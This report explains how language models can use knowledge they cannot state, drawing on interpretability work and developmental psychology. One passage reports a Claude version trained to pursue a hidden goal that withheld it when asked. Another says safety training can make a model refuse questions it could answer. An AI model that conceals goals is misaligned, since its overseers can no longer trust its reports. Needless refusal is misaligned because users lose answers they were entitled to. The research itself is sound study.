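# Knowledge a Language Model Uses but Cannot Report, and How to Elicit It

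## What it means to know something and be unable to report it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Some of what the network computes while producing an answer never appears in the answer, sometimes even when a user asks for it. Similarly, native English speakers put "big red ball" in the right order, but most cannot state the rule. Psychologists have studied such gaps in children and adults for decades. One account of how the gaps close, representational redescription, holds that the mind re-encodes a mastered skill in forms that people can eventually put into words. AI researchers study a practical version of the problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

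A simple sum shows the gap. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a stand-in for the model out of "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and followed which features influenced which others. They found two parallel routes. One route estimated the sum's rough size. A feature for adding something near 57 activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other route handled only the last digits. The 6 and the 9 together activated a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and that feature pointed to a sum ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is what the model wrote.

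Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the trace contains no such step. When they traced the 95 in that exchange, they found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not made the model switch methods.

Their explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whose human writers carry the 1, but learned to do sums separately, through whatever internal adjustments improved its predictions. Nothing in training required the way it adds to match the way it explains adding. The tracing method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the computation. The model could therefore carry the 1 in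 a part they did not see, though the two routes they did see already account for the answer.

Saying that the model knows how it adds but cannot tell us combines claims that need different evidence. Information is *encoded* when an outside observer can recover it from the numbers inside the network, even if the network never uses it. It is *used* when changing it changes what the model does. It is *reportable* when the model can put it into words on request.

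### From a prompt to a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms what has gathered at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write this as

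$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the list when only the attention step has made its addition. Because every step adds to the list, it works as a running total that all the layers share, the *residual stream*. Its value at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*, or activation.

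After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and gets one score, or logit, for each. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program outside the network picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The process repeats for the next token.

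The narrow place is the end, where thousands of numbers go in and one token comes out. Take two possible answers, "yes" and "no", with stored vectors $u_{yes}$ and $u_{no}$. The difference between their scores, the *logit margin*, is $(u_{yes} - u_{no}) \cdot h$, so only the part of $h$ that lies along one direction counts. A hidden state could separate true statements from false ones perfectly along some direction at right angles to that one, and the margin would not move. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents a mismatch of this sort in Pythia, a family of open research models, early in training. Putting the finished model's output vectors in place of the early ones raised accuracy on a grammar task, matching verbs to their subjects, from 80 to 92.5 per cent with the hidden states untouched. (The gain depends on how one lines up the two sets of coordinates.)

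Attention lets later positions use information computed at earlier ones, so the hidden states from the sum were still available while Haiku was writing its explanation. But training had apparently not produced a mechanism for retrieving the method from those states and putting it into words.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's hidden states. To probe for tense, for example, a researcher runs the model on sentences of known tense, records a hidden state $h$ for each, and fits weights $W$ and $b$ so that $g(Wh + b)$ predicts the tense, where $g$ converts the result into a label. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used in the fitting. Accuracy well above chance is evidence that the hidden states encode tense.

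The classifier, or probe, has to be simple because a powerful enough one would find nearly everything. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) recounts that, under mild assumptions, a hidden state contains exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of a document and its encrypted copy, which carry the same information about the document's topic, though a reader without the key can get it only from the original. "Encoded" therefore has to mean recoverable by a limited probe, and good studies add controls. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from its own flexibility. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, also requires the probe's answer to flip when a minimal change to the question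 flips the right answer, while readings along sham and random directions stay at chance.

An *intervention* alters a hidden state while the model is running to see how the output changes. One kind removes a property by subtracting the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along $w$, the direction a probe has found, which leaves $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$. Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state with the matching part from a different input, and concept injection adds the vector for a concept. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku's table entry for 6 and 9 as it processed a text with no visible sum, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus the year before the journal began, here 36 + 1959, and the model predicted 1995. When they swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998, which is good evidence that the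 model uses the table.

### Encoded, used and reportable come apart

Probes regularly find information that a model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these networks with 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.4 per cent for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with.

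In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the last hidden states of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. A probe on those states could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet after they removed every direction their probes could find for this property, BERT's word prediction accuracy barely changed, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7. Across six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much the model depended on the property. The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier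 layers.

The carried 1 in Haiku's explanation is one example. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that, in three-digit addition, probes detect carries with nearly perfect accuracy by the nineteenth layer of the model it examines. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, also found carries with probes, in the open model Olmo-3-7B, and then tried to change them. Pushing hidden states along the probe's direction did not work. Dalton then used pairs of problems that differed in whether a 1 is carried into a given column, chosen so that a successful swap should change only that column's digit. A method that learns which part of the hidden state to swap gave the expected answer in 12.5 per cent of 64 test pairs for the fully trained model. Copying in hidden states from the partner problem did not give the expected answer in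 any of 64 pairs.

These failures do not prove that the model ignores carries, since, as Dalton allows, it may hold them in a form that the interventions miss. Researchers can also mistake something else for a carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports an apparent carry variable in a model's middle layers that was probably the tens digit of the answer, since the two always went together in the test problems. It is safe to say that the models encode carries, but nobody has shown that they use them. Haiku is a different model, so the comparison is loose, but it gives a reason not to take self-explanations at face value. Haiku's explanation included a step of the kind that probes find and interventions fail to confirm, and it omitted the table entry that an intervention did confirm.

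Information can even survive to the last layer and go unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a vector for pain into two open models, Llama and Qwen, and then asking them to pick a description of their state from a list. At the last layer, in the position where the answer was due, a classifier could tell which vector had been injected. Llama's score for the pain option moved by -0.01, compared with 1.06 for joy and 2.22 for ocean. The experimenters did not save the classifier's accuracy for pain alone. The result is a gap between what is encoded and what is reportable, but the classifier's success does not show that the model was using the injected state.

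### What the question is about, and why the answer is missing

Anyone can check on paper that 36 plus 59 is 95. But if a model's explanation for that answer is "I carried the 1", the explanation is a claim about the model rather than about numbers, and checking it requires access to the network's internals.

Even for facts about the world, researchers disagree over what counts as knowing. A common test is whether a model correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that a model may pass with one wording of the sentence and fail with another. It also raises the question of whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Philosophers and computer scientists surveyed for the paper preferred different definitions.

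A model's claim about its own workings may also be true by luck. Suppose another model really does add by carrying. Its explanation would match Haiku's word for word, and it might come from the same textbooks, with no input from the computation it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore requires a self-report to be accurate and to share internal computation with the decision it is about.

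The two kinds of knowledge can fail separately. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examines facts that a model has stored but fails to produce, and compares these failures with the model's own statements that an answer is on the tip of its tongue. Across fourteen models, the number of such statements ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, while the number of actual failures stayed between 132 and 521. How often a model made these statements depended on its family, and they were a poor guide to which facts it had failed to retrieve. Signals computed from the model, such as how much its answers vary over repeated attempts, did predict failure, though some were only slightly better than chance.

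A model may also fail to give an answer that it is able to give. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its work on Haiku, mentions a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, although researchers could see features for it inside the model. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) notes a more ordinary case, in which safety training can make a model refuse a question that its earlier version could have answered.

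In principle, one can tell whether a model is withholding an answer or cannot produce it by changing its reasons for answering. Giving it permission, framing the question differently or returning to the earlier version of the model should recover an answer it was withholding, but do little if it cannot produce the answer. The test is less reliable in practice because a new prompt may also supply a hint, and further training that elicits an answer may have created the ability to give it.

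### How wide to draw the definition

Some definitions guarantee a gap between knowing and reporting. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, define a model's implicit knowledge as every answer that an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to text. If a model can tell legal chess moves from illegal ones, a program could use it to search all possible continuations of a game and eventually find perfect play. By this definition the model implicitly knows perfect chess, and by the same reasoning so does a child who has just learned the rules. The same applies to colouring the points of a large network with three colours so that no neighbours match, where a solution is easy to check but can take impractically long to find. The gap in these cases comes from the difficulty of the problems, so it reveals almost nothing about the model. Such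 a broad definition does no harm for Hongler and Emil's purpose, which is to create a large supply of challenges for testing and training models.

Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues narrow the idea by fixing a budget of computation, but some gap between what a model knows and what it can report is still guaranteed. A program with access to the model can quickly compute the probability the model assigns to any given sentence, but the model generally cannot state that number. Estimating it from the model's output would mean generating text until the sentence turned up, and for twenty tokens with an average chance of one in ten each, that takes around $10^{20}$ attempts. The probability is a product over twenty separate steps, and no single hidden state need contain it, so a model can be unable to report the number without ever having computed it.

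*Inside-Out* (2025) treats word probabilities, as well as the words themselves, as outward signs of what a model knows. It says a model has hidden knowledge when some function of its internal computations ranks answers more accurately than any function of those probabilities. This makes the gap measurable, but it leaves out cases where the probabilities favour the right answer and the model still does not state it. It also does not require that the model use what the internal function finds.

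In the rest of this report, *implicit knowledge* means knowledge that guides a model's performance but that the model cannot state. To show that a model has it, a researcher must identify a specific piece of information, intervene on it and see behaviour change as predicted, and find that the model fails to state it under several plain wordings, with no sign that the model is withholding it. *Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that the model can both state and apply to new tasks. When a probe is the only evidence, the information is encoded, but whether the model knows it remains open.

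By this standard, Haiku's addition table is a strong candidate for implicit knowledge, though the case is incomplete. The citation experiment shows that the model uses the table, but the evidence that it cannot describe the table is a single published exchange, in which the question was "Briefly, how did you get that?"

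## How children come to explain what they can already do

Some schoolchildren explain their arithmetic much as Haiku does. They repeat a teacher's principles perfectly, then solve problems in ways that break them. In *From meta-processes to conscious access*, Karmiloff-Smith (1986) takes this finding from a dissertation by S. Hennessy. She argues that the children learned the words separately from the procedures, which is roughly how Lindsey and colleagues explain a similar mismatch in Haiku.

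Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist who trained in Jean Piaget's laboratory in Geneva, was mainly interested in explanations that children develop from their own skills. In her theory, representational redescription, the mind re-encodes a skill several times, and each new format can be used in more ways than the last.

### From a working procedure to a spoken explanation

French uses *un* for both "a" and "one", and young children soon use it correctly in both senses. Karmiloff-Smith argues that at first they use separate procedures, one for mentioning an unspecified handkerchief and another for counting handkerchiefs. Both procedures produce the same word, but nothing in the child's mind represents this. At this *implicit* level, a procedure runs as a whole or not at all, and no other process can access its parts.

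At the *first explicit* level, the mind has copied the procedures into a format whose parts other processes can access, at the loss of some detail, such as exactly how to pronounce the word. The mind can now compare the procedures and register that one word has two functions, but the child is not aware of this and cannot talk about it. Psychologists had mostly used "explicit" to mean conscious and sayable, so by their definition the knowledge is still implicit. Karmiloff-Smith thought this definition was too crude because it left out a long stretch of development in which other mental processes can access knowledge that the child cannot yet put into words.

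After the knowledge is copied again, the child can become aware of it, but can't necessarily put it into words. One more step translates it into a common code, which links what the child knows as movement, space and language and is easy to put into words. Karmiloff-Smith presents these last two levels as speculation, and her data do not distinguish between them.

Children go through this cycle separately for each piece of knowledge, so a child can be aware of how one word works while using another by rote.

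Karmiloff-Smith observed that children go on changing how they handle a word well after they use it correctly and everyone understands them. If failure were the only cause of change, development should stop at that point. She therefore proposed that success triggers further change. Once a procedure has brought only positive feedback for a while and is stable, the child starts to recode, or "redescribe", it. Piaget, by contrast, held that conflict and contradiction drive development. In Karmiloff-Smith's account, children overlook contradictions between separately stored procedures until those procedures are stable enough to compare. She gives no measure of how stable they must be, which makes the claim harder to test.

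Performance can get worse during the comparison. French children who have used *un* correctly for some time begin to say *un de mouchoir* for "one handkerchief", which no adult says, while keeping *un mouchoir* for "a handkerchief". Karmiloff-Smith thinks the extra word helps them keep apart the two meanings of *un*, which they have only just connected. Later they drop the extra word and sound just as they did at the start, but on her account the speech now comes from a different representation.

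Redescription copies the old procedure without overwriting it, so the mind has the same knowledge in several formats and can use whichever suits the task. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* describes the result as an array of representations at many levels.

### Blocks, articles and men with two heads

The dip is easiest to see in the block-balancing studies. In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder gave 44 Geneva children, aged about four and a half to nine and a half, blocks to balance on a narrow metal rod. They saw 23 of the children again about a year later. Some blocks had evenly spread weight, while others had an obvious extra weight at one end or metal hidden inside.

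Thomas and Johnson summarise the results in their *Introduction* to a collection of Karmiloff-Smith's papers. Children of four and five balanced the blocks by feel, sliding each one along, letting go and catching it until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse in some respects because they believed that things balance in the middle, so they kept putting unevenly weighted blocks on the rod at their midpoint. Eight- and nine-year-olds stopped to consider the weight first, and some explained that one side can be heavier. The ages are rough, since Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder saw similar sequences of actions in children of very different ages, and sometimes several of them within one session.

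A variation on the task gives the best evidence that old and new formats coexist. Karmiloff-Smith reports that six- and seven-year-olds who insisted on the midpoint when asked to balance the blocks one by one could balance all of them when building a house. She thinks that when balancing is the goal, children use their newer, more explicit knowledge, in this case the false theory about midpoints. When balancing is only a means to building a house, they can use their older knowledge and balance by feel without the theory interfering. She explains a puzzle about language in the same way. Five-year-olds can repeat the last sentence of a story on request, which requires some grasp of what a sentence is, but in some tasks children over seven still deny that "the" is a word. If she is right, asking children directly is a poor way to test what they know.

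Karmiloff-Smith's 1986 study measured the gap between children's ability to use words and their ability to explain them. It covers 996 responses from French-speaking children aged 4 to 12, including 514 comments on their choice or understanding of words and 482 spontaneous self-corrections. In one task, a boy doll and a girl doll each had a room of toys, and children had to work out which doll the experimenter was talking to. If the boy had three balls and the girl had one, "lend me a ball" pointed to the boy and "lend me the ball" to the girl. Karmiloff-Smith then asked children who had chosen correctly how they knew. Younger children tended to talk about the toys ("because he's got a car"). A child of eight years and seven months explained that the wording would have been different if the experimenter had been talking to the girl.

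The self-corrections were more revealing. Some fixed real mistakes, as when a child facing several balls changed "the ball" to "the green ball". Others changed something that was already clear. A child of six years and seven months, with only one cup in sight, said "you hid a cup... the cup". Karmiloff-Smith argues that a child has a reason to make this correction only if "a cup" has come to suggest that there are other cups, which means the child has connected the two articles and now treats the choice between them as informative. The table gives, for each age, the share of all self-corrections that depended on such a contrast and the share of all comments that mentioned one.

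| Age | Self-corrections that depend on a contrast between words | Comments that mention such a contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 0% |
| 6 | 58% | 3% |
| 7 | 84% | 5% |
| 8 | 82% | 15% |
| 9 | 97% | 48% |
| 10 | 100% | 37% |
| 11–12 | 92% | 77% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. As children make fewer real mistakes, optional corrections become a larger share of the total even if their number stays the same. A comment counted only if the child mentioned an alternative wording, so a child who said "there's just one" got no credit for knowing why that mattered. These differences make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are less likely to account for its direction, because six-year-olds were already making many corrections that depended on a contrast they rarely mentioned.

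Karmiloff-Smith concludes that what children say about language reflects changes in their representations but does not guide those changes. She cites a study that complicates this conclusion, in which K. Böhme followed children learning German possessives and gender. Children who were good at detecting, correcting and explaining errors tended to perform well five months later. Good performance at the start predicted neither later performance nor later awareness. Karmiloff-Smith answers that prompting children to explain can help them without being necessary for ordinary learning. That seems fair, but it addresses only the first finding. If mastery leads to awareness, children who performed well at the start should have shown more awareness later, unless five months was too short.

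In a 1990 study, as Thomas and Johnson describe it, Karmiloff-Smith asked children aged 4–6 and 8–10 to draw a person, a house or an animal, and then one "that does not exist". The younger children drew the parts in their usual order and changed sizes or shapes, giving a man a square head, for example. The older children also moved parts around and borrowed from other categories, drawing creatures such as a half-human with four legs. She took this to mean that young children can change their drawing routine only within its fixed sequence. To check that the younger children were not just short of ideas, she asked eight more young children to draw a man with two heads. Seven laboriously drew a whole second body for the second head.

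This part of her evidence has not held up so well. She originally described the drawing routine as a "compiled procedure", which is a rigid, fixed list of commands. Spensley and Taylor (1999) re-examined this in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility* and pointed out how strong a claim it is. According to *Development of graphic formulas for the depiction of familiar objects*, many experiments count against such rigidity, and she revised the claim herself in 1992 and 1999. Later experiments also found that children aged three to six could alter a rigid part of a familiar drawing when an experimenter specifically asked them to.

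*Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*, a review by Picard and Vinter (2005), confirms that children change their drawings more freely as they get older. The fixed order in which they draw the parts of a picture constrains them less than Karmiloff-Smith supposed, though experiments disagree about how much less. The wording of the request also affects the results, so a child who fails to draw something unusual may have misunderstood what the experimenter wanted.

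### Knowledge that shows before a child says it

Other psychologists found gaps of this kind without starting from her theory. Church and Goldin-Meadow (1986) tested children aged five to eight on conservation, the understanding that pouring water from a tall glass into a wide dish leaves the amount unchanged. Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church (1993), in *Transitions in Concept Acquisition*, describe a child who explained that the dish was lower than the glass while indicating their widths, with a wide hand shape near the dish and a narrow one near the glass. Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer (1999) add that children often don't express the content of such gestures anywhere in their speech.

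These mismatches are common. *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992) classed 46 per cent of the children in the 1986 study as "discordant", meaning that their gestures and speech frequently disagreed. In both that study and a later one on arithmetic, discordant children were more likely to benefit from teaching. The arithmetic study tested 37 children aged nine and ten who could not solve problems like 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4. After training, 62 per cent of the 13 discordant children could solve both these problems and a new type, compared with 25 per cent of the other 24.

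Stone, Webb and Mahootian (1991) did not find this in 15-year-olds working on a harder reasoning task. Perry and colleagues replied that Stone's group had counted differently, leaving out explanations without meaningful gestures. They argued that an explanation in speech alone expresses a single idea, so it should count as evidence that the child is not between two ideas. When they applied Stone's rule to their own arithmetic data, the difference shrank to 53 per cent against 38 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The counting rules could explain why the two studies disagree, but they also make the finding depend on a debatable choice, in a study of only 37 children.

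Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe a similar, older result from Robert Siegler (1976), who asked children to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. Many five- and eight-year-olds based their predictions on weight alone, not on distance from the centre. But the eight-year-olds moved their heads in ways that suggested they had noticed distance, and a separate test confirmed that they had. They were also more likely than the five-year-olds to learn a better rule from instruction.

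Children can also show understanding in their eye movements before they show it in speech. In *Implicit understanding of belief*, Clements and Perner (1994) told children about a mouse that did not know someone had moved its cheese. From about two years and eleven months, most children looked towards where the mouse would wrongly expect to find the cheese. But when asked where the mouse would go, many of the same children named the cheese's real location. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing several related eye-movement tests, so this finding is weaker support than it once seemed.

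*Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries* (Siegler and Stern, 1998) looked at a much shorter gap between using a strategy and reporting it. Siegler and Stern gave German second-graders problems like 18 + 5 − 5, which a child can solve without calculating by noticing that the fives cancel. They timed each answer and asked how the child had got it. Almost 90 per cent of the children began answering too fast to have calculated while still saying they had. Most reported the shortcut after only a few more problems. A child who uses the shortcut but says "I added and then took away" is in much the same position as Haiku, except that the child soon gets the explanation right.

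In all of these studies, children use or notice something before they say it, but not all of the studies support Karmiloff-Smith's claim that mastery comes first. The arithmetic shortcut fits her claim well enough, since the children could solve the problems the long way before they found the shortcut. But the children with mismatched gestures were getting the problems wrong. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues think these children were considering two ideas at once, which is closer to Piaget's view that children progress through conflict. Karmiloff-Smith could be defended by saying that they had mastered something smaller, such as noticing width, but her claim can't be tested if any skill can be counted as the mastered one after the fact.

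### New knowledge or new access?

When a child can explain something she could not explain last year, her mind may have built a new representation, or the old one may be unchanged but available to more of her mind. Carassa and Tirassa (1994), in *Representational redescription and cognitive architectures*, argue that the theory of representational redescription is really about how a system uses knowledge, not how it represents it.

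*Beyond the mirror* (2024) raises a similar objection with an example from telegraphy. Changing the letter S into three dots lets someone send it down a wire, but the dots are no more informative or explicit than the letter. If redescription only changes the format, it can make existing knowledge more accessible but cannot produce new knowledge.

This is a good objection to the copying step, but it has less force against what follows. Karmiloff-Smith thinks the mind then compares the copies and records how they are related. Neither of the original procedures for *un* contains the fact that both produce the same word, so a representation that does contain it contains something new. The objection still matters for anyone looking for redescription in a neural network. If a network starts reporting something after training, its answers alone would not show whether training changed its hidden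 states or built a route from unchanged hidden states to the output.

Researchers also disagreed about whether neural networks redescribe anything at all. James McClelland is one of the best-known connectionists, psychologists who model the mind with neural networks. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) recalls a 1987 conference in Oxford where he presented a small network trained on examples of balance problems. Like Siegler's children, the network first used weight alone and later took distance into account. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem and missed the more important part, the redescription. In 1993 she and the philosopher Andy Clark argued in print that a trained network has finished learning at exactly the stage where a child begins to redescribe.

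In *The challenge of representational redescription*, Shultz (1994) thought that Karmiloff-Smith was underestimating neural network models, some of which already did a kind of redescription. He also thought that psychologists first needed more convincing evidence that there was something to model. McClelland came to accept her main point, that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

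He describes work with Andrew Lampinen that makes partial progress on this problem. A network's knowledge is spread across the strengths of its connections, where the network cannot operate on it. Lampinen used a pattern of activity to set those strengths in a second network, so the pattern served as a compact description of a skill. Another network could then transform the description. After learning to turn winning strategies into losing ones for some games, it could do so for others. Lampinen also tried specifying the pattern in language.

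McClelland says that Lampinen's work lacks the child's initiative, since Lampinen designed the redescription from outside, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children redescribe their knowledge themselves. Thomas and Johnson report that she eventually gave up the particular phases and levels of her 1986 model and became more interested in connectionist networks, though she returned to the general idea of redescription at the end of her career.

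### What would count against the theory

Karmiloff-Smith said that much of her 1986 account would have been refuted if five-year-olds had been able to explain how words like "a" and "the" form a system. She added that a child who gives no explanation may still have the knowledge in a form they cannot yet report.

The predictions below extend her account to any learner, including a neural network. To test them, researchers have to define in advance the skill and the level of performance that counts as mastery. They also have to rule out explanations borrowed from a teacher or a training text by checking that a learner's explanation changes when its method changes.

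1. A learner can explain a skill accurately only after performing it reliably. This fails if a learner correctly describes its own method while still getting many of the problems wrong.

2. Between performing and explaining, there is a period when the learner can use parts of the skill in other tasks but cannot describe them. Karmiloff-Smith says that it is impossible to skip this period. The prediction fails if learners go straight from a procedure tied to one task to an accurate description of it.

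3. Success is enough to bring about the change. Take learners who have just mastered a skill and let some of them go on practising without errors. They should become better at adapting the skill and, eventually, at explaining it. The prediction fails if only learners who run into errors or contradictions make progress.

4. For some skills, new errors appear after mastery, and they reflect a newly drawn connection, as *un de mouchoir* does. One smooth learning curve would refute nothing, because Karmiloff-Smith allows that many internal changes leave no outward sign. But if researchers measured many skills at short intervals and found no such errors, or only random ones, the prediction would fail.

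5. For a time after mastery, outside examples have less influence. *The development of context sensitivity in children's graphic copying strategies* derives a test of this from her model: give children examples that favour one way of copying a figure, and see whether the effect differs with age. For a network, the equivalent is to give the same examples at different points in training. If they have the same effect throughout, the prediction fails.

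6. The original procedure survives. A learner that can explain a skill should still be able to run the older version when the skill is only a means to something else, as the six-year-olds did when they built a house. This fails if the older version has gone, or if disabling the explicit version always disables the skill.

7. Explanations improve without lessons in explaining. As a learner goes on using a skill, its reports should become more accurate even if nobody supplies examples of good reports. This fails if they improve only when the training includes such examples. It is the hardest of the predictions to test on a language model, because the training text already contains such examples.

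## How psychologists test for knowledge that people cannot report

A child or adult who can't explain a rule may not know it, may know it without being able to say it, or may have misunderstood the question. Many of psychologists' methods for telling these cases apart come from disputes over one kind of experiment, in which the experimenter invents the rule and so controls what there is to learn.

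### Learning an artificial grammar

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters. He did not tell them that the strings came from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells a legal string. A letter can repeat where an arrow loops back, so one such grammar produces MVT, MTTV and MTTTVT.

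Reber then told people that there were rules and asked them to sort 44 new strings into those that followed the rules and those that did not. They sorted 79 per cent correctly, where guessing would give about 50, but could not report the rules. He concluded that they had learned abstract rules unconsciously, as people seem to do with their native language.

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets two conditions that an experiment must meet to show that people have knowledge they cannot report. The *information criterion* requires the experimenter to ask about the information that actually drives performance. The *sensitivity criterion* requires the test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does.

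A 1987 study by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues shows how a test of awareness can miss the knowledge that people used. People pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen a target was in. In each run of seven trials, the positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined the position on trial 7. Over thousands of runs, people got faster on trial 7, and they slowed down when the rule changed, yet none of them could state a rule. But the researchers counted people as aware only if they could give all four positions and the position that followed on trial 7. Trial 6 alone helped predict trial 7, because a target in one quarter on trial 6 made two quarters twice as likely as the other two on trial 7. Someone who noticed this could have sped up and explained why, but still have been counted as unaware.

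Reber's question may have had the same fault. A person who remembers which pairs of letters were common in the memorised strings can reject many bad strings without knowing any rule. Shanks and St. John cite an experiment by Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), who made some bad strings out of forbidden pairs and others out of permitted pairs in a forbidden order. People scored 22 at detecting the forbidden pairs and only 7 at detecting the forbidden orders, on a scale where 0 means random answers. They also recognised the pairs, which suggests that they were conscious of much of the knowledge they were using.

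People report more of what they know when they are given cues than when they are asked open questions. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. Their answers were enough to account for how well they sorted whole strings. They reported less when they described what they knew in their own words. Shanks and St. John infer that there is a single store of conscious knowledge and that an open question retrieves only part of it.

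This inference works only if the cued test measures conscious knowledge alone. Someone might choose a letter because it feels right, without knowing why, and the test would then measure the implicit knowledge it is supposed to exclude. Shanks and St. John admit that this assumption is strong, but answer that without cued tests, researchers would have to rely on open questions and could never show that those were sensitive enough.

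An experiment by Altmann and colleagues is harder for Shanks and St. John to explain. People studied letter strings, then sorted sequences of tones by whether they followed the same grammar. Studying the letters improved their sorting by about 5 per cent. Memory for letter pairs can't explain this, because the tones contained no letters. Shanks and St. John suggest that people had noticed a few simple regularities, for example that the first two items always differ, and could have reported them if asked. That is possible but untested, because nobody asked them.

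Asking more questions can also create the knowledge that the questions are meant to detect. One study examined how people come to like a picture that regularly appears with another picture they like. One group could later identify 18 per cent of the pairings, while a group that also made predictions during learning could identify 77 per cent.

By these standards, "Briefly, how did you get that?" was a weak test of what Haiku could report about its addition, because it is an open question with no cues. A more sensitive test would describe several ways of adding, including the one that Lindsey and colleagues traced, and ask the model which it had used. Karmiloff-Smith's comparison of children's self-corrections with their comments has a similar weakness, since the children made the corrections during a task but had to give the explanations unaided.

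### Sensitivity and criterion

A person's answer to a yes-or-no question depends both on how well they can tell the two cases apart and on how much evidence they need before saying "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering, separates the two. Suppose someone is watching for a faint flash of light. On each trial their visual system produces some amount of evidence for a flash. The evidence averages 0 when there is no flash and 2 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence above which the person says "yes".

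The table compares two people who have the same eyesight but different criteria. Half the trials contain a flash.

| Criterion | Says "yes" to a flash | Says "yes" to no flash | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (evidence above 1) | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Strict (evidence above 3) | 16% | 0.13% | 58% |

A researcher sees only the answers, but can work backwards from them. If $H$ is the proportion of "yes" answers to flashes and $F$ the proportion to blanks, then

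$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations and $c$ is the criterion's distance from the neutral point. For the strict person, $z(H)$ is −1 and $z(F)$ is −3, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 2. The neutral person has the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0.

Suppose both people are now shown two intervals, told that one contains a flash, and asked which. They only have to pick the interval with more evidence, so the criterion no longer matters, and both will be right about 92 per cent of the time. The two people differ only in how much evidence they want before saying "yes", but the strict person seems to have unconscious vision, because they deny seeing 84 per cent of the flashes and can still usually pick the right interval. The philosophers Phillips and Block describe how this "problem of the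 criterion" cast doubt on much of the early research on unconscious perception. A language model can also have its threshold for "yes" in the wrong place.

### Blindsight

The most famous case of seeing without awareness is blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The best-studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of this area in his left hemisphere after a road accident at age eight. He says he has no vision to his right. Yet in some conditions, when experimenters make him choose which way something on that side is moving, he is right almost every time.

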